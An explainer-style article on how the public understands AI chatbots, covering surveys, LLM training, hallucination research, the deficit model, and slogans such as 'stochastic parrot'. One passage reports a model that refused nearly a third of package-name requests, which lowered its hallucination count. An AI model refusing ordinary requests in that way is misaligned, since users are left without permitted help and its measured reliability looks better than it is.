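# Public Understanding of AI and the Role of Plain-Language Explainers

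## What it means for the public to understand AI

Public understanding of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people without technical training know and believe about how AI systems work, when to rely on them and what harm they might do. Most people pick this up from using chatbots, the news, films and explainers. An explainer is a text, card, video or site made to help non-specialists understand a subject.

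Surveys and public debates use "understanding" for five different things, none of which guarantees any of the others: having heard of AI, knowing how it works, feeling confident using it, trusting what it produces, and being able to judge its risks. Judging its risks means having a rough idea of what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be.

Doreen, an invented example, keeps the books for a garage. She hears about AI on the radio most days and feels quite confident using a chatbot to draft letters to customers. She wrongly supposes that it finds each reply in a huge store of answers written by the company's staff. She sensibly trusts it with a letter but not with a tax return, though her reason is mistaken, because she thinks the company probably hasn't hired any accountants to write answers. She worries about losing her job to a robot but has never thought about the customers'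 bank details that she pastes into the chat window. A lesson on how language models work would correct her belief about stored answers but might not stop her from pasting in the bank details. A one-line warning would stop that without changing her belief.

*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reported a British survey from early 2024 in which 97% of adults had heard of AI, 17% said they could explain it in detail and 28% felt confident using it. Nobody checked whether the 17% could actually explain it. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion on AI in the legal system, found that neither self-rated knowledge nor personal use of AI tools significantly predicted how much risk people would accept. General beliefs about what AI can do mattered more.

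### How developers make a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages.

Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then train the model on this text in a stage called pre-training. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the possible continuations. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. This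 process repeats over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes answers or grammar rules into the model by hand, and whatever it has learned of either is stored in the weights.

Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it on selected examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. These rewards and penalties can be based on people's preferences between answers or on an automatic check, such as testing whether a piece of code runs. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before giving a final answer.

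Doreen uses a deployed system, which combines a model with instructions, search, memory and filters, rather than the model alone. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. A chatbot with web search can report this morning's news even if its model's training ended months ago, and a filter can block a reply that the model would otherwise have given. Developers can also connect a model to tools and let it work through many steps with little supervision, and they call such a system an AI agent.

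### Why a chatbot can state falsehoods

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system produces as if it were fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traced such errors partly to pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot derive one person's from everyone else's. Kalai and colleagues compared the job of producing true statements with an easier job, sorting true statements from false ones, and used the model's own probabilities to do the sorting. For any base model trained on error-free text they proved that

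err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_sort is the share of statements it misclassifies in a test where half are true and half are false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible-sounding statements that are valid and false, and δ is a calibration error that tends to be small after pre-training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is only 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if the model misclassifies a tenth of the statements, about a fifth or more of what it produces will be false. A related result on rare facts implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

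Post-training could in principle teach the model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argued that the field's own tests discourage this. Most of them award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess, much as students do in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues proposed changing how the main tests are scored, because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the incentive in place.

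*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations for why language models state falsehoods. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The second is that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and so reward agreeable falsehoods in post-training. The proof is less bleak than it sounds, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, though it would also be useless. Developers choose how often a model should decline to answer.

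The way hallucinations are counted can change which model looks best. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers one narrow kind of hallucination, in which models invent names for software packages (ready-made code that programmers download). Five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, no better than the best model of 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate by that measure but the smallest share of responses containing an invented name, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

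### AI safety and existential risk

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the harms into malicious use (such as cyberattacks), malfunctions (such as fabricated information), and effects on society at large (such as lost jobs). It counts "loss of control" as a malfunction and defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

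Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some writers use "AI safety" mainly for work on this risk, while others use it broadly enough to cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Two people who both support AI safety may therefore want quite different things done.

AI risks also differ in the kind of evidence behind them. Researchers can study past cases of harm from AI-generated media or cyberattacks, but for dangers from future systems they depend on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. A reader who wants to judge the risks needs to know which kind of evidence supports a warning, and she can't learn that from knowing how pre-training works.

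### The deficit model and the sheep farmers

Concern about what the public understands long predates chatbots. In Britain, the landmark report is *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), which a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote for the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences. The group took understanding to include facts, the methods of science and their limits, its social implications, and a grasp of statistics and risk. They thought the level of understanding a person needs depends on how she will use it. They argued that better public understanding would make the country richer and improve its decisions, and they told scientists they had a duty to explain their work simply, without jargon or condescension.

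Critics later attacked a cruder idea under the name "deficit model". *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes it as the view that people resist new technology out of ignorance, superstition and fear, and would resist it less if they understood the science. Nerlich (2017) identified a second assumption, that knowledge travels only from experts to the public, who have none of their own to offer. Bodmer's group leaned this way in places, complaining that some people seemed to demand risk-free nuclear power stations. But they also wrote that wider understanding would not automatically produce agreement, a qualification often lost when their view is labelled a "deficit model".

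*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) is the best-known case against the model. For it, the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on their land. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. Six weeks later the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely, and some 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

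The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of plants. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile and passes back into the grass and then into the lambs. The scientists also ignored the farmers' warning that fencing sheep into hillside plots for an experiment would ruin the results, because sheep used to roaming would lose condition. They later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

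Many farmers suspected that the caesium had come from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted this, they talked about a fire at Sellafield in 1957 and the secrecy around it. The interviewers at first thought the farmers had missed the question, but then realized they were saying that people who had concealed things before might be doing so again. Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. A farmers' union representative told the interviewers, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

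Wynne concluded that people judge scientific advice together with the institution that gives it, and that their trust develops through years of dealing with that institution. He interviewed people in one district whose livelihoods were at stake, so his evidence cannot show how often this happens elsewhere. The case is still hard to reconcile with the deficit model, because a clearer leaflet on caesium in June 1986 would only have communicated the wrong soil model more effectively.

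Bauer et al. (2007) add the political objection that officials who regard the public as ignorant have an excuse for keeping it out of decisions. In 2000, a House of Lords committee called for openness and dialogue to become an integral part of scientific decision-making (POST, *Science and Society*, 2003), and two-way "public engagement" became the official ideal in Britain. The Royal Society endorsed that shift when it returned to Bodmer's subject in 2026, but it also cited a survey in which three-fifths of people felt they heard too little about science. Dialogue has not removed the demand for information, and it works better for a meeting of farmers than for the millions of people who use chatbots.

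Survey data partly support the deficit model. Allum and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts were slightly more favourable to science, after allowing for age, sex and education. On average, someone one standard deviation higher in knowledge was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. General scientific knowledge had practically no association with attitudes to genetically modified food, though knowledge of biology had some. These associations don't establish whether learning facts changes anyone's mind.

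*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally more willing to use AI, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical and feared it more. The paper's explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and their awe makes them want to use it. For tasks that did not seem to need human qualities, people who scored higher were more willing to use it. In Britain, Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* reports more trust in AI among people who say they know more about it. Both findings can be right, since the first concerns tested knowledge and willingness to use AI, and the second self-rated knowledge and trust. Tully and colleagues also warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, but this is a conjecture, because they measured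 people's knowledge and did not teach them.

### What an explainer owes its readers

An explainer has to be clear, accurate and fair. To be clear, it has to use plain language, which its intended readers can understand the first time they read it. Accuracy applies to the overall impression it leaves as well as to each sentence. How to be fair depends on the writer's purpose. A neutral writer presents the evidence and the main positions without steering the reader to one of them. An advocate tries to win support for a position or policy, but can still be accurate, and can be fair by being open about that aim and stating opponents' views as the opponents would.

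Even neutral writers have to choose what to cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is neutral in that it makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, but it concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI. Someone who read only this report might come away more worried than someone who read an equally careful survey of AI's benefits.

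The three demands can conflict. "Chatbots make things up" is clear, but a reader may conclude that they do so constantly. Adding that models invent about one software package name in twenty is more precise, but it may mislead Doreen, who will never download a package and may assume the same rate applies to her letters. A writer asked whether AI could end humanity can give a one-word answer that everyone will understand but many experts will dispute, or a page of positions and reasons that some readers won't finish. Giving both sides equal space doesn't settle what is fair, since it can make lopsided evidence look evenly balanced.

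## What people think a chatbot does when it answers

Many people believe, as Doreen does, that a chatbot finds its replies in a huge store of written answers. This belief is her mental model of the chatbot, the idea of how it works that she uses to predict what it will do. Researchers call an informal mental model shared by many people a folk theory. Folk theories are often right about one feature of a thing but wrong as a general account of it.

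The most direct evidence on what people think chatbots do comes from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm. Their analysis focused on attitudes, but they published the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to work out what people knew.

| Question | Correct answer | Main wrong answers |
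|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text (86%) | Play video games (5%); control robots (5%); manage spreadsheets (4%) |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules for writing (33%); people typed in answers to millions of questions (23%) |
| What is AI doing when it answers? | Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned (28%) | Looking up the exact answer in a database (45%); following a script of prewritten responses (21%); passing on what a human writes (6%) |
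| What is an AI "hallucination"? | The AI makes things up (51%) | It creates images in its mind (21%); too many questions have overwhelmed it (18%) |

Nearly everyone knew what a chatbot is for, but fewer than three in ten knew how it produces an answer, and a quarter would have got that right by picking one of the four options at random. Random guesses would spread evenly over the options, and only 6% of respondents chose the hidden human, so at most about 24% were guessing at random. Those guesses would account for at most about 6% of the sample choosing the right answer, which leaves at least 22% who had some reason for choosing it.

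The wording probably lowered the score. The correct option describes the system as "guessing", which sounds like a criticism of a product that many people find useful, while looking things up in a database sounds like something a computer would normally do. The four shares also add up to 100%, so people who had no idea apparently had to pick an answer. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer and that about a fifth of people choose it on some AI questions. She also said that Pew asks the public about high-level attitudes and avoids very technical questions, which helps to explain why there are hundreds of figures on how people feel about AI and so few on how they think it works.

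### Why using a chatbot doesn't teach people how it works

Regular users did no better than anyone else on the question about how chatbots answer. Among them, 27% chose the correct option and 44% chose the database option. They were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% against 52%), but that gap is too small to mean much, because only about 30% of the sample used chatbots even sometimes. Frequent users, college graduates and the youngest adults did better on the question about how AI learned to write. Young people also use chatbots more, so age may explain some of frequent users' better results.

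Using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works, because they see only a question go in and a fluent answer come out, much as they would with a very good database. Suppose Doreen, who thinks the chatbot looks up stored answers, asks for a letter to a Mr Hughes about the exhaust on his Fiesta. Nobody at the company could have written that letter in advance. That should make her doubt her theory, but she can keep it by supposing that the store of answers is even bigger than she thought.

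Asking the same question several times would be a better test. A database should return the same birthday each time, but a model asked for Adam Kalai's birthday gave three different dates. People have little reason to repeat a question once they have an answer, though. They also tend to ask about things they don't already know, so a wrong answer looks the same to them as a right one.

The database theory is also partly true of the products people use. A deployed system with web search looks things up before its model writes the reply. Many people also see generated text in search engines. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 65% of US adults said they at least sometimes came across AI summaries in search results, and 45% said they saw them often or extremely often. A paragraph that appears at the top of the results after a search seems to have been looked up.

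Most people can get by without knowing how a chatbot works. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what "LLM" stands for, 34% answered correctly and 48% said they weren't sure. Among daily users of AI tools, 41% answered correctly, but there were only about 180 of them, so they may not know more than other respondents. The gap between age groups was much larger, with 60% of Generation Z (the youngest adults) answering correctly and 18% of baby boomers. Gina King, a technology investor who discussed the results, thought the average consumer cares much more about whether a product works than how it works. The same survey asked people to rank five animals by how "AI-like" they felt. Ants came first most often, and half the respondents put llamas last, although Llama is the name of a well-known family of language models.

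Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, because they would expect a database to return nothing when a fact is missing, while a language model may well invent an answer and state it confidently. But Mishra does not test whether the people who chose the database were the ones who trusted chatbots most. The figures also suggest that people can learn that AI makes things up without learning how it works. In the sample, 51% knew that AI makes things up and only 28% chose next-word guessing, so at least 23% knew about the problem but not the mechanism.

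### Confidence and trust

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. The share who had heard at least a little about chatbots was 87%, up from 72% in August 2024.

Most people who use chatbots feel confident using them. In the same survey, 18% of adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one, 22% were somewhat confident and 8% were not confident, while 51% did not use chatbots. This is compatible with the poor scores on how chatbots work, since a person can be good at getting a decent letter out of a chatbot without knowing how the chatbot produced it.

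*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) found that 49% of American LLM users thought the models were smarter than themselves. In Britain, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* and asked those who used chatbots at least weekly how human-like the conversations felt. Only 12% said "not at all", while 45% said slightly, 36% moderately and 5% completely. Finding a conversation human-like makes it easier to anthropomorphise the chatbot, which means attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to it, but the two are not quite the same.

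Enock and Margetts also asked how far people trusted the accuracy of information from different sources. Between 63% and 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on elections, public services, climate change, health and legal matters, compared with 38% on personal relationships. Depending on the topic, weekly users' odds of trusting a chatbot were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people. Good experiences may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may be more likely to keep using them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

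The British figures are probably too high. The participants had signed up to Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and nearly six in ten had a degree. Of these participants, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC in 2026.

### Where the ideas come from

There is little direct evidence on where people get their ideas about AI, and most of it covers what they encounter, which may differ from what they believe. Films seem to matter less than one might expect. When Pew asked in February 2026 what technology people first associated with AI, 29% named chatbots and only 8% named robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another 7% named images and videos, and 3% named search engines. But a first association is a weak measure of influence, because someone can think of ChatGPT first and still get their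 idea of a dangerous AI from *The Terminator*.

People see far more text written by AI than text about it. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of Americans' web browsing. About six in ten people in the study visited a search page with an AI-generated summary, but visits to in-depth content about AI were relatively rare. This is discouraging for explainer writers, because most of their intended readers may never open an explainer.

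Chatbots are themselves a possible source of information about how they work. Rainie found that 51% of LLM users gave informal learning as their main use, but chatbots are still a minor source of news. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) reports that 2% of US adults get news from them often and 7% sometimes. A chatbot may give a good explanation of how it works, but only to users who think to ask.

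Trust affects which of these sources can correct a mistake. Enock and Margetts found that people trusted experts and online search more than chatbots on every topic, and friends and family more on every topic except climate change. But they trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media. A newspaper article warning that chatbots make things up may therefore reach some readers who trust the chatbot more than the newspaper.

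### Whether people who know more approve more

Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it, but most people expect the opposite. In an online sample of 301 people, 64% predicted that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives the team asked at a large European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

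The evidence comes from seven studies. In most of them, the team used one of two multiple-choice tests. They developed the first themselves. Its 25 questions cover where AI is used, how it works, how to use it well and how the law regulates it. For the second, they chose 17 questions from drafts by two chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT.

In one study, 1,006 Americans took the longer test and then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five jobs, such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story. Each extra correct answer was associated with a preference 0.10 points closer to the human, so people one standard deviation apart in knowledge (4.6 answers) differed by about half a point. Another study asked 1,000 people more general questions, such as whether AI products make life easier, and people one standard deviation apart in knowledge differed by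 only about a tenth of a point.

The reversal for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities comes from the last study. One group of people considered ten jobs that do seem to need them, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. A second group considered ten more mechanical jobs from the same fields, such as checking that outlet's facts and sources, and there the high scorers were keener to give the work to AI. (Fact-checking is a curious example of a job that suits AI, given how readily language models invent facts.)

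Some of the seven studies are weaker than others. The first compared 27 countries and found less enthusiasm for AI where "AI literacy" was higher. But its measure of literacy combined factors such as the number of people with AI job titles, online programming activity and coursework, which reflect a country's specialists more than the knowledge of other workers, such as bookkeepers. In the second, 42% of the 234 students failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, although the result held without them. Careless answers are a particular problem in this kind of research because someone who clicks at random will do badly on a test and may also report using tools she has never opened.

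The most damaging objection concerns the study of past use, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. People who scored lower on AI knowledge reported more use. However, only one of the five was a writing assistant like ChatGPT. The others were image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced the overall result, but then separated the text tool from the rest. After adjustment for demographics, knowledge did not significantly predict use of text AI (p = .387). Higher scores did predict lower odds of ever having tried the other tools (odds ratio 0.68). So the one study that measured past behaviour gives no clear sign that people who know less about AI use chatbots more. This objection does not affect the studies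 of stated preferences.

Other research suggests the opposite. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* reports that association among trainee teachers, and *Latent profiles of college students' AI literacy* cites work in which low literacy leads to distrust of AI and higher literacy to confidence in it. The findings may differ partly because researchers measure literacy differently. Tully and colleagues set questions with right and wrong answers. *Turkish adaptation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale (AISES)* includes a scale on which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can distinguish between intelligent devices and non-intelligent devices". People who are comfortable with technology will probably agree with that statement and also like AI, however much they know about it.

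"Approval" also covers at least two attitudes. Tully's low scorers were willing to use AI but afraid of it. Enock and Margetts found the same mixture in Britain, where 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. Weekly users were 19 points more positive than others on a scale from 0 to 100, while having a degree made almost no difference.

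Tully and colleagues suggested that marketers promote an "aura of magic" around AI to people who know little about it, though they added that they were not inviting marketers to exploit these people. The American Marketing Association's *Those who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it* (2025) points out that this approach may lead customers to overestimate what AI can do, and asks where marketers should draw the line. An honest explainer would have to counter that kind of advertising.

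People who build AI know far more about it than the public does, and they view it more favourably. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals with 212 members of the public. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. In the longer term, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect. Most of the public (74%) strongly believed that AI is incapable of creativity, but only 32% of practitioners did. The two groups were closer on consciousness, with about half of all respondents strongly rejecting the idea that AI could ever have it.

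Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to be better informed about AI and that practitioners should engage more with people outside the industry. The first conclusion is close to the deficit model, and their data can't support it, because practitioners differ from the public in more than knowledge. Many practitioners make a good living from AI, as the researchers note when discussing why 31% of practitioners, but only 4% of the public, would let companies train on copyrighted work without consent. They also recruited a convenience sample through email lists, social media and a survey-swapping site, so the 83% figure is a poor guide to the public at large.

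### Polls on risk

Better samples give a less extreme picture, but still a negative one. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that chose their respondents at random. It leaves out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys, because these can be badly wrong. In one of them, a fifth of US adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the question to a random sample.

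All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, though the percentages varied with the wording. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle option. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm.

Poll results differ. In a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, 40% of respondents were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% were both, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% in YouGov's April survey, so Fathom's sample may overrepresent enthusiasts.

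Opinions also depend on what people think AI is for. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, 19% on the economy and 17% on mental health. Opinions differ by party too. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans probably don't differ that much in what they know about language models.

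In Pew Research Center's national surveys (2026), the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 48% in 2026, but the share who were more concerned than excited was 52% in both years. This suggests that hearing more about AI doesn't by itself make people like it or fear it. The big increase in concern came earlier, between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

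The results by age are consistent with Tully's results for jobs that call for human qualities. The youngest adults were the most likely to know what "LLM" stands for and how AI learned to write, yet Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. Young adults may have other reasons for pessimism, such as having to look for a first job. Comparing age groups also can't show whether the young people who understand AI are the ones who dislike it.

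Roser's most striking figure comes from another Quinnipiac poll, in September 2026, which asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those asked, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading if even a remote possibility counts as a risk, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, and the question itself had just suggested the threat to them. People can also be concerned without knowing how AI works. If this poll and the Searchlight survey both describe US adults accurately, at least 18% of them are concerned that AI could threaten human survival and also believe that it answers questions by looking them up in a database.

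## How slogans such as "just autocomplete" mislead

Saying that a chatbot is "just autocomplete", like the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message, is a quick way to correct someone who thinks it looks up stored answers. Critics have also called language models "stochastic parrots" and ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of the web". These phrases make the technology sound less impressive than it looks, while "digital mind" makes it sound more impressive. All of these slogans serve as very short explainers, but "stochastic parrots" and "blurry JPEG" were originally parts of much longer arguments.

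### The parrot

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published twenty months before ChatGPT was released, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Much of the paper is about environmental impact and data. They cited an estimate that training one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than fifty times an average person's annual emissions. They also warned that text from the internet overrepresents younger people and richer countries, and that developers were collecting more of it than they could document.

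The parrot comes in a passage about why people find meaning in a model's output. Readers picture a writer with beliefs and intentions, and use that picture to work out what the words mean. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has no such intentions, because it learns from sequences of words without access to what anyone meant by them. Readers therefore supply the meaning themselves. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability. ("Stochastic" means random, but with some outcomes likelier than others.)

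*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) warned that fluent text would circulate with nobody accountable for it. Its example was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them". In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Emily Bender recalled feeling "on thin ice" with this part of the paper. In late 2020 most language models were components of transcription or translation systems, and few people used them to write.

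The phrase "stochastic parrot" soon became better known than the argument behind it. The American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender said in the interview with Costello and colleagues that people who believed the models could think took the phrase as an insult to the models, and that others then used it to insult people. She wished readers had thought of the verb "to parrot", since real parrots have some kind of inner life.

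As a slogan, "stochastic parrot" can suggest that a model only repeats its training text or can't do anything useful. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that introduced the phrase, made neither claim, but it did state flatly that no understanding takes place in language models.

Bender has since widened the claim herself. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared using a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. This goes too far, because developers reward models in post-training for answers that pass automatic checks, and a model that keeps getting sums right is not doing so by chance.

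### The blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. The original floor plan showed three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but all three were labelled 14.13 in the copy. To save space, the machine had stored a single image for patches that looked alike and reused it for each of them. This is lossy compression, which discards some information and later reconstructs an approximation. JPEG image files also use it.

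Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, asked readers to imagine compressing all the text on the Web to a hundredth of its size by storing statistical patterns instead of the words. They could still get the gist of a page, but never an exact quotation. Some of the text they got back would be invented, and it would look as clear as the accurate text.

Chiang offered the blurry JPEG analogy as a way to think about ChatGPT and as a corrective to anthropomorphism. He also said it "will no longer be applicable" once models produce text good enough to train new models on. The slogan leaves out this condition, which has been at least partly met, since developers now train models partly on text from other models, usually after filtering or checking it. Three days after the essay appeared, the blog post *ChatGPT as a blurry jpeg of the web* (2023) recommended it as "one of the best descriptions of the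 technology".

The JPEG analogy also explains hallucination poorly. A JPEG has to show something at every point of the picture, but a model can learn to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues traced much of the guessing to how the field scores its tests, and the analogy would not lead readers to look for a remedy there.

### Four distinctions and one question about tax

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) treats such slogans as folk theories. He argues that each describes a real feature of language models but has been separated from its original argument and is now taken as an account of the whole. He adds that experts hold folk theories too. He uses four distinctions to find the errors, and all four can come up in a single exchange with a chatbot.

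Suppose Doreen asks a chatbot with web search for this year's VAT threshold, the turnover above which a British business must register for sales tax. The system combines her question with the company's instructions and the earlier conversation, and passes it all to the model. The model predicts what should come next, in this case a search request. Other software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then predicts again and produces a sentence with the figure and a link.

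The model only predicted text, but the system looked the figure up, which illustrates Lin's distinction between the training objective and the deployed system. If Doreen thinks the chatbot is just autocomplete, she will probably dismiss the figure as a guess. If she thinks it is a database, she will trust the figure, although the search may have found an old page or the model may have misread a new one. In either case, she ought to open the link to check the figure.

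If Lin asks again, the wording may change, and perhaps the figure too. The model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations and the system picks one each time, so she distinguishes the probabilities the model has learned from any single answer.

He also separates three kinds of memory. Parametric memory is what the model's weights retain from training. Contextual memory is the text the model is currently processing, including Doreen's question and the search results. External memory is whatever the company stores elsewhere, such as logs of her chats.

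The last distinction is between competence and agency. If the chatbot adds that it was happy to help, this shows that it is good at polite English but is not evidence that it felt happy.

### The six misconceptions

Lin uses these distinctions to diagnose six common beliefs about language models.

| Misconception | What is true in it | Practical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| They are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Pre-training teaches them to predict the next word | Ignoring what a system can do with tools and further training |
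| They produce the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are probable | Accepting bland text as inevitable when other prompts or settings would change it |
| They just memorise their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Treating all output as copied, and so not checking where copying really happens |
| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during a chat, but the product may store it | Expecting a chatbot to learn from corrections, or assuming that the company keeps nothing |
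| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Assuming that anyone can undo post-training at no cost |
| They think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Crediting them with beliefs and rights, or dismissing what they can do |

Lin's best evidence against "just autocomplete" comes from FreshQA, a test of factual accuracy. Adding search results improved GPT-4's score by between 32.6% and 49.0%, with no change to the model itself. Oddly, Lin cites this result against the "average of the internet" belief. Against "autocomplete" he cites GeneGPT, a system that queries genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The models compared were different, so the tools may not explain the whole gap.

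Blandness is partly a product choice. Developers can set a system to pick the likeliest words nearly every time or to pick less likely ones more often, and the first setting produces the familiar assistant's voice. But ordinary use also seems to make writing more alike. Lin cites research in which stories that people wrote with a model's help were judged more creative individually but resembled each other more.

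The belief about memory matters most to Doreen, who pastes customers' bank details into the chat window. If she hears that a model doesn't learn from her chats, she may paste more freely. It's true that the model's weights don't change during the conversation, but the company may keep the chat in its logs and train a later model on it. The American Psychological Association tells authors that the organisation behind a chatbot "will likely have access" to what they enter. Lin criticises this advice because products differ in what they store and who can see it. The sentence is a crude description, but it is hard to improve on as a warning because most people don't know which rules apply to the product they are using.

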